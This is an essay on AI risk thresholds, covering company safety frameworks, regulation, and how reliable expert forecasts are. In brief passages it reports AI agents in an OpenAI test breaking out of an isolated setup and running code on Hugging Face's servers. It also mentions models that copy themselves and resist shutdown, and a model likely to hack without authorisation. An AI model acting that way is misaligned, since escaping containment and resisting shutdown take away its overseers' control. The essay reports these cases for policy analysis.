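# Expert Consensus in Setting AI Risk Thresholds: Reliability and Legitimacy

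## What AI risk thresholds are

An AI risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the probability and severity of harm from an AI system. If a system exceeds the limit, its developer must add safeguards, withhold the system or stop building it. Regulators have set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. Governments and AI companies took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where 16 companies committed to set out the points at which severe risks from their systems would become intolerable.

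Most of the harms that AI risk thresholds are meant to prevent have never happened. As far as anyone knows, nobody has started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, and no AI system has permanently escaped its makers' control. With no record of accidents to base thresholds on, most proposals rely on expert judgement. This raises doubts about how good that judgement is when there is so little to check it against, and about what right experts have to bind anyone else with it.

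### Four kinds of limit

People in AI policy use the word "threshold" for at least four things and do not always keep them apart.

A regulator sets a risk threshold by specifying a probability and a severity of harm. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sketched a similar threshold for AI, under which a system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

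A capability threshold names something a model can do, and crossing it triggers particular safeguards. Developers publish such thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, their policies on testing and protecting their most capable models. OpenAI's framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quoted it, sets a "Critical" threshold at abilities that present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to it. Without a probability it is not a risk threshold. (OpenAI's 2023 policy called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds" all the same, as Koessler and colleagues noted.)

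A red line marks a capability, behaviour or use as unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a red line against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without people explicitly agreeing to it and helping. Sources use the term differently. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for model capabilities, while the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) covers both harmful uses by humans and harmful behaviour by AI systems. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, seeks categorical bans on certain uses of AI systems and on building them to do certain things. A year later, AI Safety Connect's joint *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)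 urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. Regulators can measure compute easily and early, but it is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a rough guide to the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues would use compute to pick out models for closer examination, but never as the sole reason to allow or forbid one.

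### Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled type of threshold. People object to harm, and a capability matters only to the extent that it leads to harm. Different risks can also be measured in the same units. A company that estimates expected deaths or dollar losses from both cyberattacks and biological weapons can hold them to the same standard, while a company with a separate capability threshold for each may unknowingly be stricter about one than the other. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has an attractive product.

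Risk thresholds are hard to apply because AI risks are hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about malicious actors and society's weak points. A fixed limit also gives a company a motive to underestimate risk, so the motivated reasoning that the limit is meant to prevent can still distort the estimate. Koessler and colleagues concede this and suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one step of a scenario such as a biological attack.

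Capability tests are far less uncertain than risk estimates, so one proposal uses both. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. They use it to identify the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That capability becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it.

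The risk threshold informs this choice but does not settle it. A company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, because the capability brings large benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the estimates. Allowing for bad estimates is sensible, but it leaves a large loophole, since a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes.

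Experts seem only moderately supportive of using AI risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average was 1.22 for using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions, 0.56 for using them to set capability thresholds, and 0.00 for a strict rule against deploying any system over the threshold.

The alternative is to set capability thresholds without estimating risk, which is close to current practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers' thresholds often leave out the threat landscape, meaning who might attack and how. Safeguards then become hard to justify, because nobody has tied them to a particular accident. A threshold that ignores likelihood may be too lax or too strict. It may be too strict if, for example, attackers cannot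 get hold of the model or society has already raised its defences.

### Three questions in one number

A threshold looks like a single figure, but anyone who sets one has to answer a question of fact (how likely is harm at a given capability?), a question of measurement (which test result indicates that capability?) and a question of value (how much harm is too much?). An invented example pulls them apart. It uses a standard formula:

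expected annual harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × loss per successful attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate AI risk as the same kind of product.

Suppose criminals attempt 20 frauds a year, and each one that succeeds costs its victims $500 million. Without AI, 1% succeed, so the expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × $500 million, or $100 million a year. With help from a new model, 3% succeed, and the expected harm rises to $300 million. If a regulator tolerates at most $150 million of added harm a year, the total may reach $250 million, which corresponds to a success rate of 2.5%. The new model exceeds that limit.

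| Number | Question it answers | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks a year, $500 million each | Fact | Records of fraud |
| 1% success without AI, 3% with it | Fact | Incident data, or trials that compare people with and without the model |
| The test score at which a model lifts attackers to 2.5% | Measurement | A comparison of test scores with real attackers' results |
| $150 million of tolerated added harm | Value | No data; people can only object to it |
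| The line at 2.5% | Fact and value together | A change in the number of attacks, the loss from each, the 1% success rate without AI or the tolerance |

The 2.5% threshold depends on how much harm the regulator will tolerate, though it is the figure most likely to be mistaken for a technical finding. If the regulator tolerated $250 million of added harm, the threshold would rise to 3.5% even if the facts about fraud stayed the same.

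A laboratory also cannot observe how often criminals succeed. It can observe that a model solves 60 out of 100 test problems, but someone then has to judge what success rate that score implies outside the laboratory. If experts put that rate between 2% and 4%, the added harm lies between $100 million and $300 million, and the tolerance falls inside that range. Running the same 100 problems again would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the experts' judgment of what the score means.

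This method involves some value judgements that are easy to miss. "Added" harm needs a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues report that developers choose different ones, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect. In the fraud example, suppose three successive models each raise the success rate by one percentage point. Each model passes because it adds only $100 million compared with its predecessor, but together they add $300 million, twice the tolerance. The formula also treats a certain loss of $100 million a year as equal to a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion, and plenty of people would not consider these equal. Many regulators in other industries set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

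Even in mature industries, setting a risk threshold requires a value judgment. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that authorities accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in a hundred billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The activities differ, but these limits reflect how much risk each authority will tolerate, so better accident statistics would not make them converge.

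### Why past frequencies do not supply the numbers

Counting is a slow way to get even the factual figures. In the fraud example, there are 20 attempts a year. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the probability of a year with no successful fraud is 82% at the 1% rate and 54% at the 3% rate, so one such year is weak evidence of which rate is the true one. Five such years in a row would be much stronger evidence (37% against 5%), but by then the developer would have replaced the model several times.

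AI may also make attacks easier to attempt. If the number of attempts doubles to 40 a year as a result, total annual harm reaches $250 million at a success rate of only 1.25%. A capability threshold matched to a 2.5% success rate would then allow twice the intended harm.

The catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and near misses go largely undocumented. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with flood insurance, where actuaries can check a model against flood records. Validating an AI risk model would require data on the very outcomes it is meant to prevent.

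The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the odds of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures and assigning a probability to each. This method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine may fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list them for general-purpose AI in open-ended use, although methods that adapt the technique exist.

The shortage is less severe for cyber risk, which has incident data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used threat intelligence, historical cases and expert review to estimate the harm from nine types of attack without AI. But the records lack some of the information most relevant to AI risk. Trackers of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved, and damage estimates vary widely between sources.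 The baseline is also becoming harder to measure because attackers who work without AI are increasingly hard to find. Murray and colleagues had to rely on experts' estimates for uplift, meaning how much AI adds to an attacker's ability to do harm, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

There is less evidence to draw on for biological risk. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on how frequent they can have been. But that bound comes from a period when few would-be attackers had capable AI to help them, and a threshold has to limit the effect of that help.

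Loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its operators' command, has no historical precedent at catastrophic scale, but small incidents have now occurred. The campaign site *Do not accept* cites an August 2026 Reuters report on an OpenAI test in which about 700 AI agents, supposedly cut off from the internet, joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face and ran code on its servers. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) recommends monitoring incidents to provide evidence for refining red lines. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can break out of a test, but how often a breakout would become irreversible, and how much harm it would do, is still a matter of judgement.

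So experts fill the gap through structured interviews and questionnaires, a method called expert elicitation. But Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. Their paper drew on a workshop whose participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling.

### Reliability and legitimacy

When a threshold is based on judgement instead of data, it has to pass two separate tests, reliability and legitimacy. Reliability is how far a process gives repeatable, calibrated and accurate judgements. (Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.) Legitimacy is a body's right to set a limit for others, which is different from their willingness to accept that limit.

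A payments company might employ forecasters who have predicted yearly fraud losses closely for a decade and who correctly estimate how much a new AI model will add. If the company then sets the tolerable loss at $150 million by itself, although the losses will fall on strangers' savings, its limit lacks legitimacy even though its estimates are reliable. A more accurate forecast would not change that. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rejected the statement "thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" more firmly than any other of the 98 statements, with an average of −1.43. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the FAA, not the manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

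An elected parliament could also hold open hearings and enact the same $150 million, together with a test score above which no company may release a model, but take that score from one afternoon with a few advisers. Parliament would have the right to set this limit, but the score would be unreliable if the advisers would have named a different one a month later. The EU's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations comes fairly close to this case. Legislators adopted it by due process, but critics whom Schuett and colleagues cite find that existing compute thresholds are not justified by evidence.

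## How AI thresholds are set today

AI companies set their own risk thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. This arrangement took shape at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments obtained voluntary commitments from companies there, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each company promised to publish its thresholds for intolerable risk in a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each company could decide what counted as intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

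At the same summit, 27 countries also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, which the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented as a first. Two years later, the leading companies still had different thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had set them ad hoc and with limited justification, and developed a method for setting common minimums.

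METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counted nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development, figures that Anterola and colleagues cite. The other four gave no conditions for halting, although the Seoul commitments covered development as well as deployment.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

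Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the policy, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

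The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes a log of them. Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, and four more versions followed by July. In December, Anthropic's website still listed the July version, 3.4, as current.

Outside experts have a limited role. Anthropic must commission an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Under rules in effect since April 2026, the trust can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements with the company's reasoning but cannot stop a release. Anthropic describes the practice as an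 experiment because no well-established organisations do this kind of work.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how unsettled these definitions are. The company added such a threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. It wrote a new definition in February 2026, clarified it in April after readers pointed out an ambiguity, and revised it again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also considers the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, or the company expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

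Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. In its example, larger computers and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9) in a single year.

The July revision addressed the case where AI tools keep progress from slowing. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without the tools, but they keep it at 9. The tools have then doubled the pace, since two years at the slower rate would also give 3 × 3 = 9. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is supposed to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady overall trend gives less reason to expect that. The reasoning is sensible enough, but someone who worried more about how much research companies had already handed over to AI could draw the line elsewhere.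 OpenAI drew a different line, and one way to reach its most serious threshold for self-improvement is to make progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months.

OpenAI also separates advice from decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, approves the threat models behind the thresholds and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for feedback from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government "where appropriate", so the company decides when to ask for it.

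A risk must meet five criteria before OpenAI gives it a full set of thresholds. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurability differs from the other criteria because a danger is no smaller when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail one of these criteria, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, into a second group for further research. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but it means that a missing threshold may reflect a lack of tests rather than a low risk.

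OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached its highest cyber threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that between the two announcements OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the framework, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. There are good reasons to revise rules that no longer fit a new model, but it is uncomfortable that a company can rewrite a threshold in the same month that its own model reaches it.

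It is also unclear who inside OpenAI does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Both companies brought in more outsiders in late 2026. In November, OpenAI began "embedded assessments", in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Anthropic gave METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models (reported in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This should improve the evidence behind the companies' decisions. But Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision with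 its executives, and because METR now supplies evidence to both companies, the two sets of outside opinions are not fully independent.

### Cyberattack: one risk, three different rules

The companies' cyber thresholds show how much depends on wording. The table paraphrases the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Company | Threshold | What puts a model over it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
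| OpenAI | Critical | With tools but no human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind | One level | It gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | None | Nothing |

OpenAI sets its thresholds by what a model can do, and Google DeepMind by how much harm would result. Suppose a new model can break into ordinary company networks without human help. OpenAI's testers could show this in a laboratory, and the model would be over the High threshold. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much damage the model would add. If criminals could already break into the same networks with conventional software, or if defenders used the model to repair the flaws first, the added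 harm might stay below "severe scale", leaving the model under Google DeepMind's threshold.

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to what people care about, for the reasons that Koessler and colleagues gave in favour of risk thresholds. It also compares a model with a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, so a company cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous one. But an outsider can check OpenAI's threshold more easily, because doing so does not require estimating what criminals and defenders will do. Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" also has no number attached, so two analysts with the same estimate of harm could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

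Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber category without specifying either, and no later version has restored it. Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research.

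Even so, in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to a model, partly because of the risk of hacking. Johnson reports two reasons for the delay: without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and the model itself was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. Amodei said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied by January.

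So a company can be cautious about a risk for which it has no threshold. But nobody outside Anthropic could have known in advance which model would cause a delay, and if the company had released the model on time, nobody could have objected on the basis of the policy.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried to measure how firm these commitments are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), they scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices among the twelve would have scored 54%, so many of the gaps come from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

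All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a decision-maker will accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company without a stated tolerance still has one in practice, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept. But outsiders cannot examine an unwritten tolerance, and they will struggle to notice if it grows.

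Companies also scored poorly on oversight. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision.

The percentages depend on criteria and weights that the SaferAI researchers chose themselves, based on a risk-management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. A different team might give less weight to an audit department and more to a good test for biological risk. The scores also measure only written commitments, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework requires. I would be wary of reading much into the exact gap between two companies, but the finding on risk tolerance does not depend on the weights.

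The SaferAI researchers also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. If a company doesn't record what it changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned something or just lowered its standards.

The largest such change came after their study, and Anthropic did give its reasons. The first version of its policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 turned the safeguards for each threshold into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Two firm promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument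 that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no firm promise to delay in a close race against careless competitors, although it says it remains free to pause.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but any company competing to develop AI could make it. According to Freshfields' summary, the Seoul commitments contained no exception for competitive pressure.

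Companies have a better case for discretion over tests, because holding a company to a test that its own scientists no longer trust would not make anyone safer. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, arguing that fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between its current models and the next threshold, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure.

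However, this argument applies only to measurement. A company can state how many deaths or how large a loss it is willing to risk without waiting for better tests, because tests cannot determine how much risk it should accept. Immature science also does not justify having the same executives both apply the thresholds and propose changes to them.

### What the law adds

Laws in the EU and the United States now require large developers to have frameworks, but they mostly leave the thresholds to the developers.

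The EU's AI Act sets one number, a training-compute threshold that the European Commission can amend. The threshold determines which companies have extra duties, but it doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to send a safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Under the Code, a company must define risk tiers (graded levels of capability or risk) and explain how it will judge whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, but the company chooses the tiers and the criteria.

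OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian rules, has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for those levels. The company decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test results, expert consultations and attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave.

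The law seems to have widened the range of risks OpenAI considers. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which is not among the three risks that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks. The change is modest so far, because OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office and can formally alert it if they suspect a model poses a systemic risk. An alert can prompt an investigation, but the panel does not decide what risk is acceptable. According to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, EU enforcement was due to begin in early August 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI published its framework. Under the Act, the Commission can now demand information, evaluate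 models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come closer to specifying a level of harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statutes set how severe an outcome must be before a developer has to plan for it, but they leave the developer to decide what probability of that outcome is acceptable.

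The legal definition is far stricter than OpenAI's own, which counts victims in the thousands, but the capability thresholds that trigger OpenAI's safeguards have not become stricter. In its legal framework, the top two tiers for cyber risks and for biological and chemical weapons use almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model that could help to kill 60 people but not thousands falls under the law's definition, and OpenAI may believe that its old thresholds are low enough to catch such a model too. If so, somebody outside the company ought to check that claim.

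In its main policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense rather than the legal one. It deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give the published promises some force, but they may also encourage companies to promise less, because a framework that commits a company only to "consider" a pause is hard to violate. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, although the state has already opened registration for large developers, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026.

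Some of the pressure to take these decisions away from companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's policy states that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. Johnson reports that Amodei went further in November 2026, suggesting that Congress could empower a federal centre for AI standards to determine when a pause in training is warranted.

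## Reliability of expert judgement without past cases

Expert judgement about AI risk can be unreliable in three ways. A second panel might give a different answer (poor repeatability), the stated probabilities might not match how often events occur (poor calibration), or the forecasts might lie far from what happens (poor accuracy). When an event has never occurred, researchers can test only repeatability directly.

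### Repeatability, calibration and accuracy

Researchers test repeatability by putting the same question to a second panel, as medical researchers have done with guideline panels. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put nearly the same question to 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments). The median was again 0.3%.

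That is encouraging, but the same institute ran both surveys, and individual answers varied widely. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. If a regulator picked five of these people at random, their median would fall outside that range about one time in five. Large panels may therefore give more repeatable results than small ones. But two large panels can agree and both be wrong, for instance because their members have all read the same papers.

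Experts' answers also change over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two surveys that asked AI researchers when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, will arrive. The median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have learned from AI progress, or they may have followed the custom of predicting that AGI is 15 to 25 years away. Giving the same date after years of surprising progress would make a panel's answers more repeatable but hardly more trustworthy.

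Calibration needs outcomes, and plenty of them. Suppose an analyst makes 300 forecasts and uses only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 50% | 100 | 48 | 48% |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |

The analyst is well calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%.

Accuracy is different from calibration. Of the 300 events, 131 happened, or 44%. A rival who knew this could answer 44% every time and be almost perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts wouldn't help distinguish one event from another. Forecasting researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The analyst scores 0.19 and the rival 0.25, so the analyst is more accurate despite being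 overconfident.

Neither measure is much use for a single rare event. Suppose an expert puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a thousand a year, and the true chance is one in a hundred. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of the mistake, since the probability of this is 99% if the expert is right and 90% at the true rate. It would take about 3,000 such years to rule out a rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A single catastrophe would be strong evidence against the expert's estimate, but the threshold is meant to prevent one.

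An analyst could instead check a thousand different one-in-a-thousand forecasts together. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about one should come true, but there is a 37% chance that none will and a 26% chance that two or more will. There is also reason to expect mistakes at such low probabilities. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research finding that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that averaging several people's estimates does not necessarily remove the bias.

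### From questions with answers to questions without

Defenders of expert forecasts can reply with a three-step argument:

1. Researchers can score experts on questions that will soon have answers.
2. The scores measure a general skill at forecasting.
3. That skill carries over to events that have never happened.

If all three hold, an expert's good record on elections or computer prices is a reason to believe the same expert's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Methods that give more weight to better-scoring experts rely on similar reasoning.

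In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). He then collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

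Later results showed that some people do have lasting forecasting skill, at least on questions about world politics that resolve fairly soon. From 2011 to 2015, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the research wing of the US intelligence community funded four large forecasting tournaments, in which five university teams looked for the best ways to draw out and combine predictions. Tetlock's team found volunteers who beat the others year after year and called them superforecasters.

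It is doubtful that expert judgement is reliable without past cases, for reasons given by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argues that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, in learning them. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe meet neither, because there has been no such catastrophe to check estimates against and the systems change every few months. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a careful forecaster also looks up how often similar events have happened, but this helps only if there have been similar events.

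Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock among the researchers, ran a tournament on these risks anyway. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological, nuclear and other risks. They answered questions about the next few years and about catastrophes by 2100, so researchers could check whether people who were good at the short-term questions held distinctive views on the catastrophes.

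The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first to be resolved. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were nearly equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's but did not clearly beat the trend rule.

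The choice of questions partly explains this. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and anyone who habitually expects little change will do well on those. The same habit would fail badly before an unprecedented catastrophe, so a good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of one.

Forecasting accuracy doesn't look much like a single general skill either. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both cases, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' on hydrogen and less accurate on AI.

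The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar ranges of answers, so nobody can use accuracy scores to settle the dispute over long-run risk. This does not prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over to unprecedented events.

With no outcomes to score forecasts against, the institute also tried "reciprocal scoring", in which participants predicted other participants' answers and the most accurate scored highest. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, reports that high scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% overall but 3% in the top fifth of scorers, which was only five people. Superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting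 one another, and they may simply have known their friends' opinions, because they were a small social group that had often discussed forecasts together.

### Why experts and superforecasters did not converge

The two groups in the tournament disagreed most about AI. Hadshar gives these medians, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
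| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
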